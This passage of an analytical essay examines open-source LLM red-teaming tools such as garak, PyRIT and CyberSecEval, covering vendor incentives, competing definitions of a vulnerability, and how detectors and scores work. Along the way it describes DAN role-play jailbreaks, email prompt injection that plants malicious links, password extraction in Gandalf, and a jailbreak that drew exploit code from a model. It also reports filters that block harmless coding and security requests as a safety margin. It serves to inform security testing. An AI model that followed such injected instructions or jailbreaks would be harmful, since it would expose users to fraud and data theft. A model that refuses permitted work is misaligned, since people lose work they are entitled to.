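Low scores for Copilot would help Microsoft directly. Microsoft also hosts models from OpenAI and others on Azure, its cloud service, and earns money from many of the ones customers choose. It therefore probably has less reason to favour one hosted model over another than to favour Azure over other places to run a model.

It also charges for testing with PyRIT, though not through a separate subscription. In AI Red Teaming Agent, the Azure service built on PyRIT, a model that Microsoft trained for the purpose simulates the attacker, and Azure's Risk and Safety Evaluations assess the replies. At the launch in April, Microsoft (2025) said it would bill customers for using the evaluations. In November, Microsoft (2025) extended the service to agents while it was still in public preview, a trial version without a guarantee of service.

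This way of charging gives Microsoft an interest in frequent testing, whatever the results. High scores help Microsoft indirectly, because a customer who finds a weakness is likely to fix it and scan again. Charging this way also limits what PyRIT's open licence can offer, because customers can read PyRIT's code but use the attacking model and the evaluations as a service on Azure.

In its documentation for the *AI Red Teaming Agent*, Microsoft suggests using the scans to pick the safest model for a given purpose. Errors would matter more here than in a search for weaknesses in a finished application. A detector that is too strict wastes some of a developer's time when they are fixing one chatbot, but one that is stricter with some models than with others may lead a customer to buy the wrong model.

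### Meta

Meta gives away both its tests and its guardrails, so high scores for everyone would not bring in money directly. While Llama was its main family of models, Meta gained from their wide use. Businesses deciding whether to build on a free Llama model needed to believe they could make it safe, and Llama Guard and Prompt Guard helped with that. Low scores for Llama also had some political value, since Meta had linked the first version of CyberSecEval to AI companies' commitments to the White House.

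Now that Meta sells access to its models, it has a more ordinary commercial interest. Muse models compete with OpenAI's for paying customers, so Meta would profit from low scores for Muse and high scores for competing models.

In some parts of CyberSecEval, such as the code-repair test, a higher score is better, so a vendor would benefit from an error that raised its own model's score.

Whether Meta has stopped work on Purple Llama is unclear. If it has, all this matters less, because a company gains little from errors in a tool it has abandoned unless other people still quote the scores.

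### OpenAI

OpenAI has the most direct stake, because language models are its main product and developers can use Promptfoo to compare them with competitors' models. An error that lowered OpenAI's scores or raised Anthropic's could reach developers while they are choosing between the two.

The plan to build Promptfoo into Frontier gives OpenAI another, less obvious interest in the test results. A business that builds an agent on Frontier combines a model with its own instructions and data. If the agent then reveals a customer's address to a stranger, the fault may lie in the model or in how the business set it up, and a bad score for the whole agent often doesn't show which. OpenAI would gain if the tests led customers to blame the setup, which they can repair with its tools, rather than the model, which they might replace with a competitor's.

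OpenAI also intends to add reports to Frontier that help businesses document their testing and meet expectations on governance, risk and compliance. A business that needs such a report for an auditor wants a low score as much as OpenAI does. Buyers usually help keep sellers honest because they suffer if the product is bad, but this business would benefit from a clean report at once and suffer from an undetected weakness only if someone exploited it. Much of the risk would fall on the people whose data the agent handles, who do not buy the test and may never see the result.

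OpenAI also profits when companies are alarmed by weaknesses, as long as the weaknesses are in the companies' own applications. It offers its managed service to enterprises that need more coordination, review and reporting than a tool on a developer's own computer provides, and a company that has just found a dozen weaknesses with the free version of Promptfoo is a likely customer.

### Attack tools and guardrails from the same company

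NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta each maintain an attack tool and offer a guardrail that blocks some of the attacks. CrowdStrike will be in a similar position once it owns Dreadnode. It makes sense for one company to do both, because people who know which attacks work are well placed to block them, and customers have little use for a list of weaknesses they can't fix.

A company that maintains an attack tool and sells guardrails also profits most when attacks score high against the bare model and low against the same model behind the guardrail. NVIDIA maintains both NeMo Guardrails and garak, which customers can use to measure the guardrails' effect.

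A test on Microsoft's developer blog illustrates how a guardrail can affect a comparison. The test scanned a chat application that used three different models. No attack succeeded against gpt-4o-mini, an OpenAI model hosted on Azure. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time against a small Llama model and 12.5% of the time against an even smaller model called Hermes. Both of these ran through Ollama, a program for running models on your own computer.

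The author gave two reasons for the perfect result. Azure puts a content filter around the OpenAI models it hosts, and the filter caught many of the attacks. The rest reached a model that OpenAI had trained thoroughly to avoid toxic replies. The author predicted that gpt-4o-mini would also score 0% on OpenAI's own service, without Azure's filter.

Even if all three models received the same attacks, the scores do not show which model is safest, because only one had Azure's filter. The scores are still useful to someone choosing what to deploy, since the filter comes with Azure. The author explained the filter, but a customer who saw only the three percentages would probably attribute the whole difference to the models.

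Microsoft recommends Azure AI Content Safety filters, or safety instructions based on its templates, for applications in use. Customers can scan with PyRIT and buy a filter from another company, but many probably won't, because the Azure filter is already there.

Guardrail developers can also learn exactly which attacks a tool contains. In the garak paper, NVIDIA's researchers and their co-authors warned that defenders try to score well against known weaknesses without worrying whether their defences will hold against new ones. The NeMo Guardrails team could block every disguise in garak's collection and bring the attack success rate close to zero, yet still let through a disguise that garak lacks. This could happen without any intent to mislead. A customer can reduce the risk by testing one company's guardrail with another company's tool, which is fairly cheap because the tools are open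 source.

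## What counts as a vulnerability in a language model

An attack success rate means little until someone has decided what counts as a failure. In ordinary computer security, the meaning of "vulnerability" is fairly settled. NIST, the American standards institute, has published several definitions, all of which describe a weakness that somebody could exploit. The definition that matters most in practice is in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which bind the organisations that issue CVE numbers.

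CVE defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example by reading data they should not see, altering it or putting a system out of action. The definition also includes a set of conditions that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". A hospital's rule that only staff on the ward may open a patient's record is an explicit policy. The requirement that its login page not display everyone's passwords is implicit, because no hospital writes it down.

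CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, defines a vulnerability solely in terms of security policy on its reference page *Vulnerability*. CERT/CC also describes a vulnerability more loosely as an undesirable and probably unintended feature that lets an attacker do things they otherwise couldn't.

These definitions suit programs with a specified behaviour. The hospital's system should open a record for a ward nurse and refuse a visitor. If a visitor gets in, the developers can look for the faulty check and fix it. An older CVE wording, which appears in Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* and NIST's *Vulnerabilities*, described a vulnerability as a weakness in a product's "computational logic" that is usually fixed by changing the code.

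Nobody can specify in advance exactly which replies a language model should give. A user who asks for a birthday poem would accept any of millions of poems, and the developers can't list all the unacceptable ones. A chatbot uses the same kind of computation to explain how to pick a lock as to explain how to bake bread. The user hasn't entered a forbidden part of the system either, since anyone may type a message and receive a reply, so any fault is in what the text means.

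A single reply from a language model may also prove little, whereas a banking site that shows one customer another's balance has a flaw even if it does so only once. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), a proposal for reporting faults in AI systems, points out that problems in machine-learning models have to meet thresholds of statistical validity. One unhelpful answer to a loan applicant might be due to chance, so a tester would need to compare the model's answers to many similar applicants to show that it treats a group unfairly.

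The current CVE definition no longer mentions computational logic, and the CVE Program forbids the organisations that issue CVEs to decide a case solely on whether the product uses AI. It also advises them that getting around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique is normally not a vulnerability. Guardrails nearly fit that description, and refusal training arguably does too. Whether a jailbreak fits the definition therefore depends largely on how much one reads into an implicit policy.

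### Failure relative to a policy

According to the garak paper, by NVIDIA researchers and others, what counts as a vulnerability depends on the policy. The paper builds on an idea from Eric Wallace and colleagues that attacks arise from a conflict between an application's builder, its user and text from outside tools. For instance, a user might tell a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions, or a web page might tell an assistant to do something its user never asked for. A tester can recognise such a conflict only by knowing what the builder wanted.

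The researchers conclude that an attack requires documentation or other explicit knowledge of the builder's policy, and that "if no policy exists for the model, there is no failure mode". They write that getting hostile text out of such a model may be bad form but isn't a security issue.

What counts as a vulnerability in ordinary security also depends on what a product's maker has promised. Under the CVE Program's rules, an attack that requires physical access normally counts only if the product has a feature, claim or policy meant to resist it. For example, if a thief can keep guessing a phone's passcode after ten wrong tries, that is a vulnerability only if the maker promised a protection such as erasing the phone at that point.

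The definitions differ over what can be implicit. The CVE Program allows reasonable expectations to count where a maker's documents are silent, and it tells the issuing organisations to treat surprising default settings as vulnerabilities. The garak researchers ask for explicit knowledge, which leaves more of the decision to whoever writes the policy.

The vendor of a commercial model usually decides what counts as a vulnerability in it. MLCommons, an industry body that develops AI benchmarks, similarly describes jailbreaking as getting a system to do something its developers did not intend. If a vendor drops its rule against giving doses of medicines, replies that used to break the policy become acceptable, and the attack success rate should fall although the model hasn't changed. The vendor may have a good reason to drop the rule, but someone who compares the scores from before and after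 would think the model had become safer.

A stricter policy can make a model look more vulnerable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set the model's filters to block many cybersecurity requests that were probably harmless, to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. A wider margin makes more jailbreaks possible because users must now bypass the filter for requests the model would previously have answered. A cautious vendor could therefore look worse than a careless one in a test that counts only bypasses.

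Vendors also disagree about what deserves protection. In a later post on the same filters, Anthropic said its jailbreak work does not cover techniques that make Claude models reveal their system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, because it publishes those prompts itself. A company that keeps its system prompt secret could reasonably treat the same behaviour as a leak.

A bank that builds a chatbot can write its own policy instead of using the vendor's. The garak paper recommends running the tool first, so that the results help a decision-maker draw up the rules. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't quite fit the principle that a failure requires a policy, because garak logs successful attempts as failures whether or not the user has a policy. The failures logged in a first scan are better understood as behaviours that the bank may or may not decide to forbid.

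### Harms that no policy mentions

If only a breach of policy counts as a vulnerability, a vendor can escape blame by not making a rule. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* proposes extending disclosure to flaws beyond security, since many serious reports of bias in the press and on social media may not fit the accepted definition of a vulnerability. For example, a hiring assistant that marks down applicants from one district may break no security rule and involve no attacker, but it still does harm.

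*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, distinguishes a weakness in a system from its impact. It divides impacts into security impacts, such as stolen or altered data, and safety impacts, which consist of illegal or harmful content such as hate speech or the encouragement of self-harm. The team also plays the part of ordinary users who run into a failure by accident, so its definition of a vulnerability does not require an attacker.

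The red team works out its categories of harm with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, following a company-wide standard. The people who build a single product therefore can't exempt it from a category by leaving that category out of its instructions, though the standard is still a policy that Microsoft wrote.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by a researcher at the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that American government agencies judge how serious each jailbreak is, partly by how dangerous the resulting content actually is. The paper still defines a jailbreak by what the developer considers dangerous, so companies would keep part of the judgment. As with Microsoft's standard, someone has to decide what is dangerous, but the agencies have the advantage of not selling the model.

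### Effects on a system

Other organisations define a vulnerability by what happens to a computer system, so bad text alone doesn't count. Microsoft uses the older CVE wording, which takes this approach and covers much less than the company's own red team looks for. OpenAI (2025) likewise limits its policy on issuing CVE numbers to flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software and data.

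NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a jailbroken model is still working as its makers trained it, and that the failure is in the application that didn't detect or limit the hostile request. The model itself is a file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it and passes it text.

NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field such as a website's search box. The database runs them as designed, and the fault lies with the website for passing them on. NVIDIA treats theft of training data the same way. It makes one exception, for a model in which an attacker has planted a hidden behaviour by tampering with the training data, because that defect is in a particular file that users can identify and replace.

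NVIDIA's argument makes practical sense. A CVE number is useful because people can use it to identify which product to fix. A CVE entry for one model's susceptibility to jailbreaks would apply to every other model too, and customers would have no patch to install.

But NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy mentions only confidentiality, integrity and availability, and leaves out the half about violating a security policy. The comparison with databases is also weaker than it looks, because developers can reliably separate database commands from user input but have no equally reliable way to keep a model from treating an email as an instruction.

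The CVE Program's rules assign vulnerability numbers according to whether a shared component can be used securely. If it can, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own number. If it can't, a single number covers them all, which in effect puts the fault in the component. NVIDIA could correctly reply that a language model can be used securely if it has no access to anything valuable, but that would rule out many of the assistants and agents that companies now sell.

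NVIDIA's view also suits it as a company that releases models, because its customers build most of the applications. The view still leaves NVIDIA with some responsibility, since it also makes software for running models. A customer who scans a model with garak, which NVIDIA calls a vulnerability scanner, may get a list of successful jailbreaks that NVIDIA would not call vulnerabilities in the model. The two uses are consistent if garak's "vulnerability" means any unwanted behaviour and the post is only about CVE numbers, but the customer has to know that the word has two meanings.

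### Four findings in one scan

A single scan can find a jailbreak, a leak of private data, a false statement and a piece of offensive text. These are classified very differently under the definitions of a vulnerability.

| Finding | Does it break a policy? | Does it do harm? | Does it affect a system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Yes, if the policy forbids the reply | Depends on what the reply makes possible | Usually not, unless the model can also take actions |
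| Prompt injection that leaks data | Yes, at least an implicit one | Yes | Yes |
| False statement | Only if the policy covers accuracy | If someone relies on it | Rarely |
| Offensive text | Depends on the application | Depends on who reads it | No |

A flaw that leaks data is easy to classify as a vulnerability. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that follows a scammer's hidden instructions and puts a malicious link in its summary of the user's messages. If the user clicks the link, it may steal data or install malware. This counts as a vulnerability even if the assistant's maker has published no rule against it, because there is an attacker, a victim and damage to a computer.

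A jailbreak usually gives the user only text, and any victim is elsewhere, such as the target of a fraud that the text helps to write. Security catalogues differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. An entry on prompt injection in a public catalogue of weakness types, reproduced by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, includes a warning that jailbreaking may have a different root cause.

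A model's false statements usually involve no attacker, but some create a security weakness. Some of garak's probes ask questions that the model can't realistically work out, and count a confident wrong answer as a hit. Others test whether the model recommends software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name and wait for programmers to install it, which the garak paper gives as the reason for these tests. Two false statements found in one scan may therefore need very different responses.

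Whether offensive text counts as a vulnerability depends especially on the setting. One of garak's probes checks whether a model will complete an ethnic slur. A shop would want to know if its chatbot does this, while a researcher building a hate speech filter may need a model that does.

Companies treat these findings differently when outsiders report them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) reports acceptance rates of 90% for conventional security flaws, 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful or unsafe output, 27% for jailbreaks and 17% for false statements.

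A total that combines all four is therefore hard to interpret. A customer who fixes false statements first because there are more of them may leave a single data leak open. Garak can group its results under several published classifications, including OWASP's, and its developers warn that different groupings lead to different headline results.

### Hard cases

By the garak researchers' argument, a model released without any published policy can't fail, at least until someone who uses it writes one. In practice, testers often infer a policy from the model's behaviour. If a model refuses a plain request and then answers the same request in disguise, its maker probably meant it to refuse. CNAS illustrates jailbreaking with such a pair of requests.

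Getting around a model's refusal does not always reveal a vulnerability, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests by mistake, and bypassing a mistaken refusal hurts nobody. A leak of private data is clearly a vulnerability, since any user would expect an assistant not to send their mail to strangers.

It is harder to say what counts as a vulnerability in a model released without refusal training, because there are no trained refusals to get around. The garak researchers tested two models of roughly this sort for toxic replies. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that simply continues text, produced them 17% of the time, and "Wizard uncensored", whose name suggests it lacks restrictions, did so 5.7% of the time. The garak paper lists both alongside GPT-4, which has had refusal training.

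The figures make sense as a test of the attack method, which drew toxic replies from every model. Using them to rank failures would conflict with the paper's own principle, unless someone had a policy for GPT-2 that forbade toxic text. The researchers say it is pointless to treat garak's results as a benchmark. Someone concerned with harm would still want to know about the 17%, because a company might build a chatbot on such a model without realising what it lacks.

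A jailbreak can make a model break its maker's policy and still give the user very little, such as information found in any good library. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks measures how far the reply takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. If it takes them no further, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated "informational".

Anthropic rates a jailbreak by what it lets a model do that other tools can't. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been a serious problem, but one that finds it today scores zero because every scanner detects it.

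This became a dispute in June 2026, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the American government barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic then reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, and it classed the jailbreak as minor. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity was still contested.

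The government lifted the controls by 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. So Anthropic treated the jailbreak as something to fix even though it said the replies had given attackers nothing new.

Measuring what a jailbreak adds also has weaknesses. A jailbreak's score on Anthropic's scale depends partly on whether a reply would help experts as well as novices. But a novice who would never have found the right book, or understood it, could gain a lot from a patient explanation. The score also depends on what other companies release. If a competitor released an equally capable model that refused nothing, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would score close to zero, even though dangerous help would have become easier to get.

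Finally, a detailed description of a murder by poisoning would be a failure from a model that tutors children, but not from one that assists a crime novelist, who would consider a refusal the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly point out that the same model poses a far greater risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. Resilient Cyber adds that the same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer-service chatbot than in an agent that can change a company's live systems.

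A test of the bare model can't settle such cases, because the audience and the model's access to other systems depend on the application. The operator of the novelist's assistant or the tutor knows both, so its policy is a better guide than the vendor's general rules. But sexual material about children would be a failure in either product, whatever the operator's policy. And if the description of the poisoning included a working dose and a way to avoid detection, it might comply with the policy for the novelist's assistant and still help someone carry out a real poisoning.

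## How a tool decides that an attack has succeeded

A detector labels each reply in a scan as a successful or failed attack, and the attack success rate is the share labelled successful. The detector may be a list of phrases, a small classifier or another language model, and each kind makes different mistakes. A scan can collect thousands of replies, and nobody compares each one with, for example, a bank's policy on what its chatbot must refuse.

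### One run, step by step

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compares garak, PyRIT, CyberSecEval and Giskard. All four have the same basic design, though the paper calls the detector an evaluator. The steps are easiest to follow in garak, which has a separate part for each.

In garak, a part called the harness connects the probes with the detectors. By default it uses the detectors that each probe recommends, so the person who writes a probe normally also chooses how garak marks the replies to it. garak's *Managing it* describes an alternative harness that runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector.

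The probes then send their prompts. Users can add "buffs", which alter the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them or by translating them into another language and back. The target answers each prompt several times. The default was ten answers in late 2024, but an example configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* sets the number to three. That example is for NeMo Auditor, an early-access product that NVIDIA has built on garak.

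Each detector scores each answer from 0.0 (no hit) to 1.0 (a successful attack). A threshold, 0.5 in NVIDIA's example, then turns the score into a pass or a fail.

NVIDIA's garak prints a row of results for each pairing of a probe and a detector. In its README, a row that ends in 840/840 means that the target gave 840 answers, ten to each of 84 prompts, and all of them seemed acceptable. If even one answer is bad, garak marks the row FAIL and prints the failure rate beside it.

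At the end of a run, garak produces a web page that lists the most successful probes first, and a log of every prompt, answer and mark. The log is probably the most useful output for anyone who doubts a score, because they can mark the same answers again with a different detector. A second log contains only the successful attacks. According to the garak paper, users can retrain garak's attack-writing model on this second log, so a detector's mistakes can affect later attacks as well as the current score.

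### How garak's detectors mark a reply

Most of garak's detectors search for patterns in the text. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) classed 82% of the built-in detectors in version 0.13.2 as rule-based. The other 18% use a model.

Some of the rules look for signs that an attack worked. DAN ("do anything now"), a well-known family of jailbreaks, tells the model to play a character without restrictions and to label the answers it gives in that role. The detector looks for labels such as "DAN" or "Developer Mode" in the reply. It therefore counts a success when a model prints the label and then gives harmless advice, and misses one when a model complies without printing the label. NVIDIA's researchers and their co-authors admit that detectors of this kind recognise a single known problem and don't generalise to new ones.

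The detector for invented software packages is closer to a fact check, because it looks up each name in a public index such as PyPI, which lists Python packages. But it could miss the most dangerous case, where an attacker has registered an invented name. The name would then be in the index, and the detector would accept it unless it ignored recent additions.

Other rules look for a missing refusal. According to garak's reference documentation, the MitigationBypass detector counts a success when a reply contains none of the refusal phrases on its list. The phrases come from ChatGPT's refusals in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations used to train the open model Vicuna. If a model refuses in different words, the detector marks the refusal as a successful attack.

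A model can fail a test by returning an empty reply. To check its own parts, garak includes a dummy target that always does this. According to the README, the target will fail any test that requires an answer, such as one that expects the model to refute a false claim.

garak also has a newer refusal detector, a small classifier whose developers trained it on about 19,900 synthetic examples. It should cope better with unfamiliar wording than a list of phrases does. But it has the same definition of success, which is that the model did not refuse. If a model answers a request for malware with a rambling paragraph about computer science, it hasn't refused, so either detector would probably count a successful attack although the attacker got nothing useful.

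A tool can also use a classifier to judge the content of a reply. The garak paper compared how often seven models gave toxic replies. A classifier trained on a public collection of toxic comments scored each reply, and the researchers counted replies scoring above 0.5 as toxic. The reported rates depend on that classifier and cutoff.

garak's developers check some of its detectors against replies that people and language models have labelled. *Detector Quality Metrics* defines two main measures: recall, the share of real successes that a detector catches, and precision, the share of its hits that are real. The developers have not evaluated every detector, and they caution that these measures may mean little for detectors that only search for a marker.

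### PyRIT's scorers

In practice, PyRIT's scorers are mostly language models, though they can also be rules or classifiers, according to the PyRIT paper by Microsoft's red team. A tester describes success in ordinary words, and a model judges whether the target's reply fits that description. The model can answer true or false, choose a category or give a number on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

Microsoft's team demonstrated this on Gandalf, a game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the attacks and got through the first four of ten levels. In one reply, the chatbot gave the password with a space between every letter, so a search for the password itself would have missed it. The scorer returned "true", with the explanation that the reply contained a secret word in a cryptic form.

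This flexibility makes the wording of the question important. If a tester asks whether a reply "helps with fraud", one judge may count a general description of how frauds work and another may count only usable instructions. A tester who uses a five-point scale also has to decide whether a 3 is a success before calculating an attack success rate.

The scorer also determines when a multi-turn attack ends, so its errors change how much of the attack the target faces as well as the recorded result. If it wrongly records a success at the second message, the attack stops before a real success that would have come at the sixth. If it misses a real success, the attack continues and may produce another.

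PyRIT saves the conversations, including each prompt before and after any disguise, so a person can check the scorer's decisions. Using a language model as the judge also costs money, which may be one reason garak still relies on rules. Erez and colleagues calculated that using xAI's Grok-4.1 to judge a whole garak scan of up to 100 prompts per attack category would add $5.25 to the cost of the scan. That is cheap for an occasional scan but adds up for a team that tests every code change.

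### CyberSecEval's Insecure Code Detector

Meta's CyberSecEval measures how often a model suggests insecure code, which requires a different kind of detector because the model's reply is a program. According to Brokman and colleagues, Meta's security experts wrote the rules for its Insecure Code Detector. The detector applies them through static analysis, which examines code without running it. One rule might flag a function that copies text into memory without checking whether the text fits.

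CyberSecEval's test starts from a database of insecure code. In the "auto-complete" version, the model receives the ten lines before a known flaw, and the test measures whether the model reproduces the flaw. In the "instruct" version, CyberSecEval turns the insecure example into a request in ordinary English, and the model writes the code from scratch.

Rules about code are usually more precise than rules about refusals, since a programming language has a fixed grammar. But a rule can flag a risky function where it does no harm, or miss a flaw that depends on how several parts of a program interact.

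CyberSecEval uses the same detector to find the insecure examples it builds its tests from. If the rules omit a kind of flaw, the tests are unlikely to include prompts aimed at it, and the detector will miss it if a model produces it. The rules are public, so a model vendor could use them to remove insecure examples from its training data. That would make its models safer against the listed flaws, but the score would not show whether they had improved on others.

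### The attack success rate

Erez and colleagues write the attack success rate as a formula that includes the detector:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(x_i, M(x_i))$$

N is the number of attempts, x_i is the prompt in attempt i, and M(x_i) is the model's reply to it. D is the detector, which gives 1 if it judges the attack successful and 0 if not. The formula averages these scores, so if the detector judges 30 of 100 attempts successful, the result is 30%.

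The score depends on the detector as much as on the model. Changing the detector can change the score even when the prompts and replies stay the same. Erez and colleagues give an example of a reply that a keyword detector marks as a successful attack but a language model correctly classifies as a refusal. Brokman and colleagues found notable errors in the detectors of all four tools they compared.

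### A worked example

Suppose a detector catches 60% of real successes and wrongly flags 10% of refusals. It checks 100 attempts on model A, of which 20 succeeded, and 100 on model B, of which 40 succeeded.

| Model | Real successes | Successes caught | Refusals flagged by mistake | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 24 | 6 | 30 |

Model B is actually 20 points worse than model A, but their scores differ by only 10. Model A's score is correct only because the detector missed eight successful attacks and counted eight refusals as successes, so the errors cancelled out.

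Suppose a detector correctly flags 60% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 10% of failed ones. If t is the true success rate, the detector reports on average 0.6t + 0.1(1 − t), which equals 0.1 + 0.5t. Scores would range from 10% for a model that refused everything to 60% for one that always gave in, and any true difference between two models would shrink by half. A tester who knew both error rates could work backwards to the true figures, as long as the rates were the same for both models.

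A tool that checks replies against a list of refusal phrases may make more errors on some models than on others. Suppose model A belongs to the tool's maintainer, whose staff built the list from their own model's replies. The detector recognizes all of model A's refusals, so the model scores 12, the number of attacks that really succeeded. A competitor's model is exactly as weak, but the detector mistakes eight of its refusals for successes, so it scores 20. Nobody intended this, and each phrase on the list is a genuine refusal.

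The advantage can be large enough to reverse a ranking. If there are no false alarms, model A's score is 60% of the number of attacks that really succeed against it. With 33 successful attacks, it would score just under 20 and look slightly safer than a competitor with only 20 successful attacks against it.

garak's list of refusal phrases has a similar bias, but not one that obviously helps NVIDIA. Because the phrases come from ChatGPT, the detector should recognise refusals best in OpenAI's models of that period and in models that learned from their conversations, such as Vicuna. Nemotron would benefit only if it refused in similar words. Most likely the developers used ChatGPT's refusals because there were a lot of them in a public dataset.

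Measuring the detector in advance doesn't fully solve the problem. On model A's replies, the detector in the example has a precision of 60%, since 12 of its 20 hits are real. It makes errors at the same rates on model B's replies, but its precision there is 80% because B's replies include more real successes. garak's developers combine precision and recall into a score called F1, which would be 0.60 on A's replies and 0.69 on B's. On their scale, the detector would be "moderate" for A's replies and "good" for B's.

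Chance adds to the uncertainty. If the attempts are independent, the difference between scores of 20 and 30 out of 100 has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about six points, so a reported gap of 10 could easily be due to chance. With a perfect detector, the true gap of 20 would be more than three times its standard error. A longer scan would reduce the chance variation, but it wouldn't correct the detector's errors.

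### Where a maintainer's choices enter

The detector is only one of the places where a maintainer's decisions affect the scores.

A tool's developers first choose which attacks to include. In 2024 all of garak's probes were in English, so a model vulnerable to attacks in Turkish could still score well. PyRIT could already translate its prompts. garak's *Writing a Probe* asks for a reference for each new probe, preferably an academic paper, and otherwise a blog or social media post. The references help users check where an attack came from, but asking for them probably also tilts the collection towards attacks on the models that researchers write about most.

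Most users never change the default settings, so the maintainer's choice of which probes run by default matters almost as much. The author of a garak probe sets a flag that determines whether default scans include it. In NVIDIA's table of probes, a probe that tries to get toxic language out of a model is marked as default, but a probe that asks for a harmless test code that antivirus programs recognise is not. The size of a default scan can also change a lot between releases. NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration* lists about 29,000 requests for a default scan in one release, and another edition of the page lists about 79,070.

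The maintainer also supplies the detector and its threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a veiled insult that a toxicity classifier scores at 0.45 doesn't count as a successful attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would catch it but would also flag more replies that are harmless. If one company's model tends to produce veiled insults and another's swears openly, the threshold affects their scores differently.

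When a language model judges the replies, both the model and the company that sells it matter. PyRIT lets testers use any model it can attack as a judge. At least half of the targets in the 2024 paper were OpenAI models, on OpenAI's own service or on Azure, though Microsoft now also lists models from Anthropic and Google. A judge could be more lenient towards replies in the style of its maker's models, and the seller earns money from every judgement. Microsoft's paid service also uses Microsoft's own evaluations to mark the replies. A tester can reduce the risk of leniency by using a judge from a company that didn't make any of the models under test.

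Maintainers also decide which outside contributions to accept. Microsoft reported in 2024 that it had accepted every external contribution to PyRIT, and that a partnership with Stanford had added two published attacks. Accepting every contribution doesn't guarantee a balanced collection, because the result still depends on who contributes. Users can ask garak's developers to cover a new weakness, but the developers don't promise to do so, according to the tool's *FAQ*. Brokman and colleagues judged that extending CyberSecEval takes expertise in both security and AI, so outsiders would find it harder to extend.

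### garak's overall score

The maintainer's choices have the most influence when a tool reduces a scan to one number. garak offers such a number, from 1.0 to 5.0 (higher is better), and its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* explains the calculation.

Garak gives each pairing of a probe and a detector two grades from 1 to 5 and uses the lower one. The first grade is based on the pass rate, which is the share of answers that were acceptable, and the second on how that rate compares with other models'. The developers set the boundaries between grades from their experience with the tool.

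The developers compare each tested model with a set of reference models, which they call a "bag". garak's *Calibration* explains that they look for recent models of various sizes, take no more than two from any one provider and prefer models with downloadable files because these are easier to test. The comparison produces a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a model is above or below the bag's average. If the bag's average pass rate is 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points, a model that passes 70% of the time gets a Z-score of +1. A weaker bag would make every tested model look better by comparison, but it couldn't raise a grade above what the pass rate earned, because the lower of the two grades counts.

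Then garak sorts the pairings by tier, a ranking of how much each probe matters. Only tiers 1 and 2 count towards the overall score. For each, garak calculates a harmonic mean, an average that one low value pulls down sharply, and gives tier 1 twice the weight of tier 2.

Suppose a model has grades of 5, 5 and 2 in tier 1 and two grades of 4 in tier 2. The harmonic mean of tier 1 is 3.33, and the overall score is 3.6. If the developers had put the probe graded 2 in tier 3, it would not count. Tier 1 would average 5, and the model would score 4.7 for the same replies.

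garak's reference page on tiers gives the principles behind the ranking. Probes that point to a security risk come first, and the page states that content safety, or making models say rude things, is not part of security. Microsoft's red team, by contrast, counts hate speech among the harms it looks for. garak's encoding probes, which the README used to show that ChatGPT was more vulnerable than an older model, now generally belong to tier 3 and so have no effect on the overall score.

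The page also defines a low pass rate as one below 40%. A model that fails 55% of the attempts in a tier 1 probe has a pass rate of 45%, which is not low by that definition, though it might still look poor against the reference models. For finished systems, the page suggests a stricter standard that treats any tier 1 pass rate below 100% as a sign of possible weakness. A bank should probably use the stricter standard, since an attacker may need only one success.

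The developers have begun to give users more control over these decisions. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes an experimental feature that includes a policy on which traits a model should and should not have. That would bring results closer to the garak paper's principle that a failure requires a policy, though someone would still have to choose a detector for each trait.

### Why garak's results are not a benchmark

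A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing models. NVIDIA's researchers and their co-authors argue against using garak's results this way, partly because users can customise every run, so results should vary with context. The researchers want garak to help people discover weaknesses they hadn't thought of, whereas a benchmark requires them to know in advance what to look for.

They also argue that a fixed set of prompts becomes less informative over time. Developers learn to handle the known prompts, which sometimes end up in a model's training data, so scores rise although the models may be no safer against new attacks. The first version of garak's own attack-writing model has this problem because its developers trained it on a public set of hostile conversations that many companies had already used to teach their models what not to say.

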